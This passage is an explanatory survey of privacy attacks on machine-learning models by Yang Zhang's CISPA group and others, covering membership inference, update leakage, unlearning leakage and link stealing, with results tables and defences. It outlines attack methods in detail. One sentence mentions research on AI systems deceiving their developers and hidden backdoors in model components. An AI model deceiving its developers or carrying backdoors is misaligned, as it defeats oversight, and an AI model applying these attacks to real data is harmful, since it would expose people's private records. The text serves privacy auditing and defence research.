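# Yang Zhang's group at CISPA: membership inference and privacy attacks on machine learning

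## The research group and the question of what a model reveals about its training data

A trained machine-learning model can retain traces of the particular examples it learned from. Yang Zhang's research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre, studies what outsiders can recover from those traces. Much of the group's work concerns membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. A reliable answer can expose a private fact about the person the record describes. Auditors also use membership inference to test whether a model leaks information about its training data.

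The group's papers on the subject began with membership inference and later covered other attacks. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reduced the resources and knowledge that a membership inference attack requires. *Updates-Leak* (2020) and a paper on link stealing, posted the same year, presented attacks that draw inferences from comparing two outputs of a model. *ML-Doctor* (2022) combined several attacks in one assessment tool.

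### The group and its work

According to CISPA, Zhang came to CISPA and Saarland University in 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher with Michael Backes, became a research group leader in 2019 and has been on the faculty since 2020. ML-Leaks appeared online in June 2018, so it predates the group in its present form. Ahmed Salem is the first author, and his co-authors are Zhang, Backes, Mathias Humbert, Pascal Berrang and Mario Fritz.

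The group aims to use machine learning to assess and reduce the privacy risks of data such as social-network and biomedical records, and to investigate the privacy risks of machine learning models themselves, according to its CISPA page, *Research Group Yang Zhang*. Its biomedical work includes *Membership Inference Against DNA Methylation Databases*, by Hagestedt, Humbert and colleagues, and MBeacon, a paper on sharing DNA methylation data safely. MBeacon won a distinguished paper award at the NDSS security conference in 2019, as Ruffing (2019) reported in *Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS*.

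The group's 2026 publications extend well beyond training data to hidden backdoors in third-party model components, language-model agents that work out where a photograph was taken, and AI systems that deceive their developers. The group also still publishes on inference attacks. *InferPilot* (2026) presents an agent built on the language model GPT-4o that carried out such attacks on 20 target services without human help, at an average cost of $0.627 a run.

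### Why a model's output can betray its data

Most of the attacks in this literature target classifiers, models that assign each input a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. For a photograph, a classifier might return 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for fox. These probabilities, called posteriors, add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest. An attacker with black-box access to the target model, the model under attack, can only send it inputs and read the posteriors. An attacker with white-box access can also see the model's parameters and internal values.

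Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on the training records. Part of this improvement doesn't carry over to new records, which is called overfitting. The usual measure is the overfitting level, the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on unseen data. An overfitted classifier tends to be correct and confident on records from its training data (members) and less confident on other records (non-members). This difference shows in the posteriors, so an attacker with only black-box access may be able to exploit it.

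The harm depends on what the members have in common. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with one disease, perhaps to set drug dosages. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. The worry arose earlier in genetics, where Nils Homer and colleagues showed in 2008 that someone with a person's genome could tell whether that person was in a study by comparing the genome with the study's published statistics.

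*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) criticizes how researchers test for this harm. In most experiments, researchers randomly select members from a pool and use the rest as non-members. If everyone in the pool has lung cancer, learning who was in the training set reveals nothing about anyone's health. This is a problem with the experiments more than a reason to doubt the threat. An attacker who has a stranger's clinical measurements, but not the diagnosis, would still learn the diagnosis from membership. However, the relevant non-members in that case are mostly people without the disease, and an attack's score on a pool of patients does not show how well it would distinguish them from members.

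### The shadow-model attack of 2017

The attack that Shokri and colleagues posted in 2016 and published the following year set the pattern for the field. The attacker wants to train a classifier to recognise members, the records in the target model's training data, but has no labelled examples because outsiders don't know which records are members. Shokri and colleagues solved this by building imitations of the target whose training records they knew.

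The attacker starts with a shadow dataset, which contains records of the same kind as the target's training data but separate from them. The attacker draws several training sets from this dataset and trains a shadow model on each, copying the target's structure and training method as closely as possible. Shokri and colleagues used 20 shadow models for a dataset of shopping records and 100 for small photographs. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of records from outside its training set. The attacker labels the posteriors for the training records "in" and those for the other records "out".

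That produces many posteriors for records whose membership is known. The attacker groups them by the record's true class and trains one attack model per class, because a classifier's posteriors differ between classes regardless of membership. To test a record, the attacker sends it to the target model and passes the posteriors to the attack model for that record's class, which returns a probability of membership.

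Membership inference relies heavily on whether the target model predicts the right class and how uncertain it is. Shokri and colleagues measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where n is the number of classes and pᵢ is the posterior for class i. The value is 0 when all the probability falls on one class and 1 when it is spread evenly over all of them. Where the attack succeeded, members and non-members differed visibly in both prediction accuracy and uncertainty.

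They scored the attack by precision, the share of records it labeled as members that were members, and recall, the share of all members that it found. Half of the test records were members, so random guessing gives a precision of 0.5. The results below are for models trained through Google's commercial prediction service. The overfitting level is the difference between training and test accuracy.

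| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Overfitting level | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 |
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| Purchases, 20 classes | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
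| Purchases, 50 classes | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 classes | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Visited locations, 30 classes | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 |

Across the purchase models, the attack's precision rises with overfitting, from about 50% to nearly 100%. But the number of classes rises too, and more classes give the attacker more posteriors to use. Overfitting alone also doesn't determine how well the attack works. The location model is slightly more overfitted than the 50-class purchase model but much harder to attack. On the 100-class purchase task, a model from one configuration of Amazon's service had an overfitting level of about 0.50, against 0.34 for Google's, yet the attack's median precision was 0.84 on the Amazon model and 0.94 on the Google one. A low overfitting level is therefore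 a good sign but doesn't prove that a model is safe, and comparing the levels of two different kinds of model does little to show which leaks more.

The attack makes the strong assumptions that the attacker knows the target's structure and holds data from the same distribution. Shokri and colleagues relaxed both. An attacker who does not know the structure can train the shadow models through the same commercial service that the target's owner used, which is how they attacked Google's and Amazon's models. To replace the data, they tried noisy and synthetic records. Replacing 20% of the features in the location records with random values lowered precision from 0.678 to 0.613. For the purchase records, they also generated shadow data by querying the target itself, changing random records step by step until the target classified them with enough confidence. Precision stayed high, at 0.896, but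 recall fell from 0.994 to 0.526, and each synthetic record took 156 queries on average. They warned that this method might not work for high-resolution images.

When a locally trained purchase model returned only the predicted class, without the posteriors, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. The attack still did better than guessing because a model's mistakes on members differ from its mistakes on non-members. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy to 77% at a moderate setting and raised the model's test accuracy from 66% to 72%. A much stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but lowered the model's test accuracy to 63%.

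### How to measure an attack

All these scores come from tests in which half the records were members. An attacker in the world will rarely face such a mixture, and precision depends heavily on it. Recall goes by a second name, the true-positive rate; its counterpart, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags. If p is the share of members among the candidates, then

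precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

The precision of a membership inference test depends on what share of the records are members. Among 10,000 records, half of them members, a test that finds 95% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members will flag 4,750 members and 250 non-members, a precision of 95%. If only one record in a hundred is a member, the same test flags 95 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members. Its precision falls to about 16%, meaning that about five of every six flagged records are non-members.

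*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) attributes this base-rate error to much of the literature, including the claim by Shokri and colleagues that their results indicate a risk to health-care data. Shokri and colleagues' own figures support the criticism. Their attack on a locally trained hospital model had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.95, which implies a false-positive rate of about 28%. With one member per hundred candidates, its precision would be roughly 3%. How much this matters depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who knows that a person was a patient at the hospital that supplied the data starts with a far higher share of members among the candidates than someone trying names from a whole city.

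Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not change with the share of members, but it is an average over every possible threshold, including ones so lax that no attacker would use them. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that averages are the wrong way to judge privacy. They described two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is dangerous.

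Carlini and colleagues found much the same pattern in a real classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack assumed that the smaller the model's error on an image, the more likely the image was a member of the training set. This rule was right 60% of the time on an even mixture of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where the rule should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The rule was good at recognising non-members, which is of little use to anyone trying to expose a person in the data.

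They proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of members an attack finds when it may wrongly flag almost no non-members. The shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues looked much weaker by this measure. At a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, it found 0.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, although its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members was 59.6% and 74.5%. Their own new attack found 8.4% and 27.6%. It uses shadow models to estimate, for each record, how confident a model would be with and without that record in its training data. The measure has since become the convention, and *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it, with AUC as a supplement.

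*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that a low false-positive rate does not account for how rare members are. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the CIFAR-10 rates just given imply a precision of about 3% for the older attack and 46% for the newer one. Even the newer attack would then be wrong slightly more often than right when it labeled a candidate a member.

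Any such test covers only the attacks that someone has thought to run. Differential privacy instead guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation such as training. In its strictest form, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so no membership attack can have a true-positive rate above e^ε times its false-positive rate. At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand can identify at most about 0.27% of members. But a small ε can make the model much less accurate, as Shokri and colleagues noted.

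## ML-Leaks: membership inference with fewer assumptions

The attack by Shokri and colleagues needed many shadow models, a way to copy the target's structure, and data resembling the target's training data. In ML-Leaks, presented at the 2019 NDSS conference, Salem and colleagues removed these requirements step by step, describing three attackers who each need less than the one before.

The experiments used eight datasets. Six came from the earlier work: census records (Adult), handwritten digits (MNIST), visited locations, purchases, and the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The other two were newsgroup posts on 20 topics (News) and photographs of 19 people (Face). As before, half the test records were members. The target models were small even for their time. Salem and colleagues used a convolutional network with two convolutional layers for images, and a network with one hidden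 layer of 128 units for most other data.

### One shadow model

The first attacker has data from the same distribution as the target's training data. They train one shadow model on half of it and keep the other half as known non-members. They then take the shadow model's three largest posteriors for each record, sorted from high to low, and train an attack model on them to tell members from non-members.

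Sorting discards which class each posterior belongs to, so the attack model learns only how the probability is spread, and one attack model can serve every class. On CIFAR-100, this attack reached a precision and recall of 0.95. The older method, with ten shadow models and 100 attack models, reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.94. Salem and colleagues also varied the number of shadow models from one to ten on four datasets and found no significant difference.

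The attack also worked on Google's commercial prediction service, which did not let customers choose or see the type of model it trained. Salem and colleagues trained both the target and the shadow model through the service. On the purchase data with 100 classes (Purchase-100), the attack had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89, compared with 0.89 and 0.86 against their own local model.

An attacker who cannot use the service that trained the target model has to guess the model's structure. Small errors in this guess had little effect. On Purchase-100, a shadow model with half the target's hidden units, batch size and regularisation still gave a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.83. But the attack performed poorly when the shadow model was of an entirely different type, such as a random forest (a collection of decision trees) used against a neural network.

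Salem and colleagues proposed the combining attack for targets whose model type is unknown. The attacker trains a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on the same data, then pools the posteriors from all three to train one attack model. Against a neural network or a logistic regression, the results were within 0.02 of those from an attack that used the correct type. Against a random forest, precision fell from 1.00 to 0.94 and recall from 1.00 to 0.93. The method assumes that one of the attacker's models has the same type as the target, which is plausible when only a few types are in common use.

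### Shadow data from an unrelated task

The second attacker has no data similar to the target model's training data and trains the shadow model on whatever dataset is available. With newsgroup posts as the shadow model's training data, the attack on the CIFAR-100 image classifier had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93, almost as good as when the shadow model was trained on CIFAR-100 images.

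This works because the attack model's only input is the target's top three posteriors, in sorted order, not the posts or images themselves. An overfitted classifier might give a member posteriors of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and a non-member 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, whether the classes are newsgroup topics or kinds of animal. Salem and colleagues checked this explanation by plotting the top three posteriors from different targets on a two-dimensional map. For News and CIFAR-100, members and non-members formed separate clusters, with the same boundary for both datasets. They found no clear clusters for MNIST and Purchase-10, and the attack did not transfer between those two.

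Unrelated data sometimes did better. A shadow model trained on Purchase-10 gave 0.93 and 0.92 against the News target, compared with 0.88 and 0.86 for one trained on news data. On Google's service, a shadow model trained on location data gave 0.80 and 0.78 against a Purchase-100 target. The attacker also avoids the many queries that Shokri and colleagues needed to generate synthetic records.

When Salem and colleagues compared their three attackers, they used the second attacker's result with the dataset that worked best for each target. But an attacker who does not know any of the target's members has no direct way to find out which dataset that is.

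### No shadow model

The third attacker trains no models. They query the target with a record and call the record a member if the largest posterior exceeds a threshold. Before fixing a threshold, Salem and colleagues measured how well the largest posterior separated members from non-members, and found an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. Entropy and standard deviation of the posteriors worked about as well.

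To set the threshold, the attacker generates 1,000 random inputs, such as images with random pixel values, and queries the target with them. These inputs are almost certainly not in the training data, so they stand in for non-members. The attacker takes the largest posterior for each input and sets the threshold so that only the top 10% of these values exceed it. This worked well for most datasets, including CIFAR-100, but not for Purchase-10. Salem and colleagues did not apply it to Adult or News, where the range of possible feature values was unclear. A single fixed threshold, such as 0.5, did not work across datasets.

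This attacker does not need to know the record's true class, which can be an advantage with medical data. But the rule gives the same result whether the model's confident answer is right or wrong, even though a wrong answer is good evidence that the record is not a member.

### How much overfitting explains

The attacks worked best on the most overfitted targets. On Adult, the target's training accuracy was 2 percentage points above its accuracy on unseen data, and the first attacker's precision and recall were about 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 78 points. Salem and colleagues also trained the location and Purchase-100 models for 10 to 100 passes over the data, and the attack improved as training went on.

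The CIFAR-100 target classified only 22% of unseen images correctly, and the 78-point gap implies that it classified practically all of its training images correctly. An attacker who knew each image's true class could call an image a member whenever the target classified it correctly. That rule would find practically every member and wrongly flag 22% of non-members, for a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 1.00. The 0.95 in ML-Leaks is better, and the attacker gets it without knowing the true class, but it was measured on a model too inaccurate to be worth deploying.

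### Dropout and model stacking

Since overfitting helped the attacks, Salem and colleagues proposed two defences that reduce it. One of them, dropout, randomly removes a fixed share of a neural network's connections in each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. With half the connections removed, the first attacker's precision on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.95 to 0.61 and recall from 0.95 to 0.60, while the target model's accuracy went from 0.22 to 0.21. Dropout made the target more accurate on more than half the datasets, including Purchase-50, where accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.83.

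Dropout barely changed the attack on News, and on MNIST the third attacker's recall rose with dropout. Removing three quarters of the connections in the Purchase-100 model brought the attack down to 0.53, close to guessing, but also made the model less accurate.

Model stacking works for any type of classifier. Two models each produce posteriors for a record, and a third uses both sets to make the final prediction. The three models train on separate records, so each record directly influences only one of them. On News, where dropout had failed, stacking cut the first attacker's precision and recall by 28%. But this leaves each model with less data to learn from. Stacking reduced the target's accuracy more than dropout did on several datasets, including the purchase data. The Face dataset was too small to test stacking on.

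In these tests, the first attacker knew about the defence and used it when training the shadow model. Later defences often looked strong because their designers had not tested them against such an attacker.

### Disguising or withholding the posteriors

One of them, *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019, including Zhang and Backes), leaves the trained model unchanged and adds noise to its posteriors. The defender trains their own classifier to recognise members, then searches for a small change to the posteriors that makes this classifier equally likely to predict member or non-member. The change never alters the predicted class, and the defender applies it with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit. Jia and colleagues expected noise that misled the defender's classifier to mislead an attacker's as well, and in their tests it brought attacks close to random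 guessing.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) attacked the same kind of defended models with simpler methods. These methods compare a single number, such as the posterior for the true class, with a threshold for each class that the attacker learns from shadow models.

| Dataset | Best attack, no defence | MemGuard, as first reported | MemGuard, re-tested | MemGuard, checking only whether the prediction is right |
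|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 81.1% | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Texas hospital stays | 79.4% | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

The figures are attack accuracies, for which guessing gives 50%. The last column shows why MemGuard failed. MemGuard never changes the predicted class, so it cannot hide whether the target model classified a record correctly, and on these overfitted models that alone revealed most of what the attacker could learn. Song and Mittal also noted that four of the six attacks in the original evaluation were not adapted to the defence.

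They found a similar problem with adversarial regularisation, a defence that trains the target model to mislead a membership classifier. The reported attack accuracy against it on Purchase-100 was 51.6%, but they measured 59.5%. Early stopping alone, at about the same test accuracy, gave 59.2%.

Song and Mittal also corrected the weakness in the third ML-Leaks attacker's rule. Their modified entropy takes the true class y into account:

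−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i log(1 − p_i).

It is zero for a fully confident right answer and infinite for a fully confident wrong one, whereas ordinary entropy is zero for both.

A model's owner could go further and return only the predicted class. Salem and colleagues did not count this as a valid defence, because attackers can copy a model even from its predicted classes. Li and Zhang (2020) tested this defence with two attacks in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*.

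In the transfer attack, the attacker uses the target model to label a shadow dataset and trains a shadow model on those labels. The attacker then computes the shadow model's loss on a record, which is the negative logarithm of the posterior for the true class. The loss is small when the shadow model is confident and correct. A small loss suggests that the record was in the target's training data, even though the shadow model was not trained on that record. On one CIFAR-10 target, the attack's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.815 for an attack that checks only whether the prediction is correct.

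The boundary attack needs no shadow dataset. The attacker alters an image until the target's predicted class changes, then measures the size of the change. Members usually need a larger change, because an overfitted model is more certain about them. On the same CIFAR-10 target, the average change was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The attacker can use random images to set the threshold between members and non-members, as in ML-Leaks. With 131 queries, the AUC was 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, and it levelled off after about 2,500 queries. In some cases the boundary attack beat the ML-Leaks attack, which uses the posteriors. Only heavy regularisation stopped both label-only attacks, and it could make the target much less accurate.

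### The attacks under a stricter measure

Carlini and colleagues' criticism of average scores also applies to ML-Leaks. In *SeqMIA*, another paper from Zhang's group and collaborators, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the first ML-Leaks attack both by averages and at a low false-positive rate. They targeted a larger image classifier trained on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Accuracy on an even mixture | AUC | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
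|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Leaks, one shadow model | 92.3% | 0.966 | 1.19% |
| LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' attack | 88.4% | 0.961 | 19.91% |
| SeqMIA | 95.9% | 0.992 | 37.03% |

The ML-Leaks attack is more accurate than LiRA on average, but it finds about one seventeenth as many members when false positives must be rare, because it applies the same rule to every record. For example, a model may make a confident prediction on a clear, typical photograph of a horse even if it never trained on that photograph, and the attack will then wrongly classify the photograph as a member.

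LiRA instead estimates what is normal for each record. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without. The attacker then takes each model's posterior p for the record's true class and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), whose values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained on the record and another to the rest, then calculates how much more likely the target model's value is under the first curve than under the second.

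ML-Leaks' finding that one shadow model is enough applies to learning how members look in general. Learning how a particular photograph looks as a member takes many shadow models, and Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most of their datasets.

In SeqMIA, the attacker trains a copy of the target model on the target's posteriors and saves the copy after each pass over the data. The attacker then tracks how measures such as a record's loss and entropy change across the saved copies. In the later stages of training, the loss tends to fluctuate less for members than for non-members. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, learns these patterns from a shadow model that the attacker copied in the same way.

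However, the CIFAR-100 target in this comparison correctly classified 100% of its training images but only 29.6% of unseen ones. Against a traffic-sign classifier with 92.3% test accuracy, SeqMIA found only 0.75% of members at the same false-positive rate, though this was still the best result among the attacks compared on that model.

### What current evaluations find

A model's overfitting level is a less reliable guide than ML-Leaks suggested to whether an attacker can confidently identify members of its training set. Carlini and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with 90% test accuracy and an ImageNet model with 65%, both of which had perfect accuracy on their training data. The attack had a higher AUC on the more overfitted ImageNet model, but the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

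*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) offers a better indicator, the average loss on unseen data divided by the average loss on training data. Jebreel and Sánchez's standard CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy gap of only 6 points, but its loss was 71 times as high on unseen images as on training images. They then retrained the models with stronger measures against overfitting, including dropout, and repeated the attack with 256 shadow models.

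| Model | Test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members LiRA found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on other images | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| Purchase-100, standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchase-100, 50% dropout and a stronger penalty on large parameters | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

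These results support the basic idea behind the ML-Leaks defences, even against a far stronger attack. They also show that an attacker would struggle to set the threshold. Researchers usually set it using the target's own members and non-members, which a real attacker does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from shadow models, aiming for almost no false positives. On the less overfitted CIFAR-10 model, precision was then about 91% if one candidate in ten was a member and 67% if one in a hundred was. The attack also flagged considerably different records when they repeated the training.

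But a low rate across a whole dataset can hide people who are badly exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure each image's risk separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members overall but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

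Training thousands of models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend adding a few hundred deliberately vulnerable records, such as mislabelled images, to the training data and measuring the attack's success only on those. In this test, five defences leaked far more than their earlier evaluations suggested. One of them, HAMP, randomises the posteriors while preserving the order of the classes, an approach similar to MemGuard's.

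None of the five defences did as well as a carefully tuned version of DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits each record's influence on a training step and adds noise. To match the other defences' accuracy, Aerni and colleagues had to add so little noise that the mathematical guarantee became meaningless, but DP-SGD still protected the planted records better in practice. They did not test dropout or stacking, and Jebreel and Sánchez's dataset-wide rates do not measure how well dropout protects the most exposed records.

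The first and third ML-Leaks attacks are still used as benchmarks. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes both among nine methods. It distinguishes an audit, in which the tester knows the true members and can choose the best settings for each attack, from a realistic attack, in which the attacker must choose the settings using their own data. How well a method performs depends heavily on which of the two applies and on the measure used. An auditor worried about exposing patients needs an attack that labels few non-members as members, while a developer searching for unauthorised records in the training data needs one that misses almost none.

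## Updates-Leak and link stealing: what two outputs reveal when compared

The ML-Leaks attacks use only the target model's output on the record being tested. Two later papers from Zhang's group compare outputs. In Updates-Leak, the attacker gives a model the same inputs before and after an update and uses the changes in its outputs to infer what data the owner added. In link stealing, the attacker compares one model's outputs for two members of a network, such as two users, to infer whether they are connected.

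### Reading an update from the change in posteriors

Owners often update a model by training it further on newly collected data, because starting again is expensive. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, asked whether someone who can only query the model could recover the new data. Their attacker sends the model 100 fixed inputs before the update and joins all the posteriors into one long list, y. After the update, the attacker sends the same inputs and gets a second list, y′. The posterior difference is

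δ = y − y′.

With ten classes, δ contains 1,000 numbers. A small neural network, the encoder, compresses them to 64, and a decoder turns those into a guess about the new data. To train both parts, the attacker builds a shadow model, makes 10,000 separate updates to it with known records, and computes δ for each. Salem and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 updated versions of the target. The targets were small classifiers for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Insta-NY, a dataset of Instagram check-ins in New York. The Insta-NY classifier predicts a location's category from the times of its check-ins.

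The simplest of their four attacks infers the class of a single added record. It was right 97% of the time on Insta-NY, 96% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on MNIST, compared with about 29% for guessing on Insta-NY and about 10% on the other two. Training on one photograph of a ship probably raises the posterior for "ship" on many of the 100 inputs, which would make the class easy to recover.

In the second attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct the record itself. The attacker first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then redraws it, and uses the redrawing half as the decoder. On CIFAR-10, the attack's mean squared error was 0.014, about half the error from picking a random image of the right class. On MNIST, where digits of one class look much alike, the random pick's error was only 22% higher than the attack's. The autoencoder's error on CIFAR-10 was 0.0043 when given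 the original image, so the attack missed much of the detail the decoder could produce.

### Reconstructing a hundred records

The other two attacks deal with larger updates. One estimates what share of the new records belongs to each class. For updates of 100 CIFAR-10 images, it identified the most common class correctly 29% of the time, almost three times as often as guessing. Salem and colleagues drew these updates at random from a balanced dataset, so the classes were always close to even. They did not test updates dominated by one class, where knowing the mix would matter most.

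The last attack reconstructs all 100 records. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images from random noise and a discriminator, D, learns to tell them from real ones. Such generators often produce only a few kinds of image. To prevent this, Salem and colleagues added a "best match" term to the loss. Written so that lower is better, the loss is

Σ_x min_x̂ ‖x̂ − x‖² − Σ_x̂ log D(x̂),

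where x is a record in the update and x̂ is a generated one. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, although the generator needs D(x̂) to be high.) The first term finds the generated image closest to each real record and penalises the distance between them. A record with nothing similar among the generated images therefore adds a large penalty, so the generator has to cover the whole update. The second term rewards images that look real.

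The attacker generates 20,000 images, sorts them into 100 clusters and keeps the image nearest the centre of each. Salem and colleagues paired each of these images with a different real record and compared the error with two baselines that do not use the target model. One clusters the attacker's own data in the same way, and the other uses the average of the attacker's records in the correct class. The baseline errors below are calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

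| Dataset | Attack | Clustering the attacker's own data | Average of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| MNIST | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Insta-NY | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The attack beats both baselines on every dataset, but on MNIST its reconstructions are barely closer to the real digits than a class average. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions are blurry; for a photograph of an aeroplane, the closest generated images show a smudged aeroplane on a blue background. An attacker could learn from this that the update included something like an aeroplane against the sky, but could not recover a particular photograph.

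These errors are not comparable with those for single records. A class average should be closer to an image than a random member of the class is, yet the random CIFAR-10 image in the single-record test had an error of only about 0.029. The two experiments probably scaled the pixels differently.

Salem and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions. Using a shadow model with fewer and smaller layers than the target model reduced the attack's performance by less than 2%. When the attacker had check-ins from Los Angeles instead of New York, accuracy in inferring a single record's class fell from 0.97 to 0.89, and the error for 100 records rose to 0.73, no better than the class average in the table.

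The updates tested contained at most 100 records, all new to the model, and most involved a single training pass. Increasing the number of passes from two to ten made the attack on the class mix about 25% stronger. Owners who mix old data into an update, or retrain from scratch, would also change the posteriors in ways unrelated to the new records. The attacker must query the model before and after the update, with no other update in between.

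Adding random noise to the posteriors lowered the accuracy of the single-record class attack on CIFAR-10 by 17%, but barely affected the reconstruction of 100 records. Salem and colleagues suggest that the generator tolerates noise because noise is already part of its input. Another possible explanation is that many of the reconstructions' features come from the attacker's own data, which the added noise does not affect.

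### Repeated updates and deleted data

Later researchers mostly studied the narrower question of membership. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022), Matthew Jagielski and colleagues ran a membership attack on each version of a repeatedly updated model and combined the scores, which identified members better than attacking one version.

Owners also change models to remove data, for example when someone uses the right to deletion under European law. Removing a record's influence from a trained model is called machine unlearning, and the most direct method is to retrain without the record. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the original and unlearned models' posteriors for a deleted record. In several cases this revealed the record's past membership better than ordinary membership inference did,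 especially on models with little overfitting. Such models produce similar posteriors for members and non-members, but a record's posteriors can still shift when the owner deletes it. A deletion request can therefore reveal that the requester's data was in the training set. The attack also worked when the owner deleted a group of records together, or added and deleted records in the same update.

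*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to the records that remain. Its attack uses the difference and the sum of the two models' posteriors to classify records as deleted, retained or never used. It was right 95.6% of the time on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, compared with about a third of the time for guessing. The model owner in that test used SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those affected by a deletion.

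They also ran the ML-Leaks attack on the records that stayed in a CIFAR-10 model's training set. It labelled 80.3% of them as members before the deletion and 90.9% after the owner retrained the model without the deleted records. This comparison counts only true members, so part of the rise could come from the attack labelling more records as members whether or not they were. Of the three defences they tested, dropout balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy or returning only the predicted class.

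### Why linked nodes have similar posteriors

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a network, for example research papers connected by citations. Each node has attributes, such as the words a paper contains. In each layer, the model combines a node's values with those of its neighbours. A common type, the graph convolutional network, computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW),

where H has one row of values per node, Â mixes each row with the rows of the node's neighbours, W contains the learned parameters and σ is a simple non-linear function.

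In a two-layer graph neural network, a node's posteriors depend on every node within two steps. If two nodes are linked, each contributes to the other's result, and the neighbours of one are within two steps of the other. Their posteriors therefore tend to be similar. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, He, Jia and colleagues (2020) used this similarity to infer links from the posteriors alone. In their setting, the owner trains the model on the whole graph, and a user requests a prediction by giving only a node's identifier. The model then uses all the node's links, including the one the attacker wants to discover.

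### Eight attacks from three kinds of knowledge

An attacker may or may not have each of three things: the nodes' attributes, some of the graph's links, and a shadow dataset with its own graph. This gives eight combinations, and He and colleagues designed an attack for each. They tested the attacks on three citation networks and five chemical datasets. The table gives the AUC for Citeseer, a citation network, and ENZYMES, a chemical dataset. For attacks that use a shadow dataset, the score is for the best of the seven available.

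| Attack | Attributes | Some links | Shadow dataset | Citeseer | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no | 0.959 | 0.635 |
| 1 | no | no | yes | 0.965 | 0.747 |
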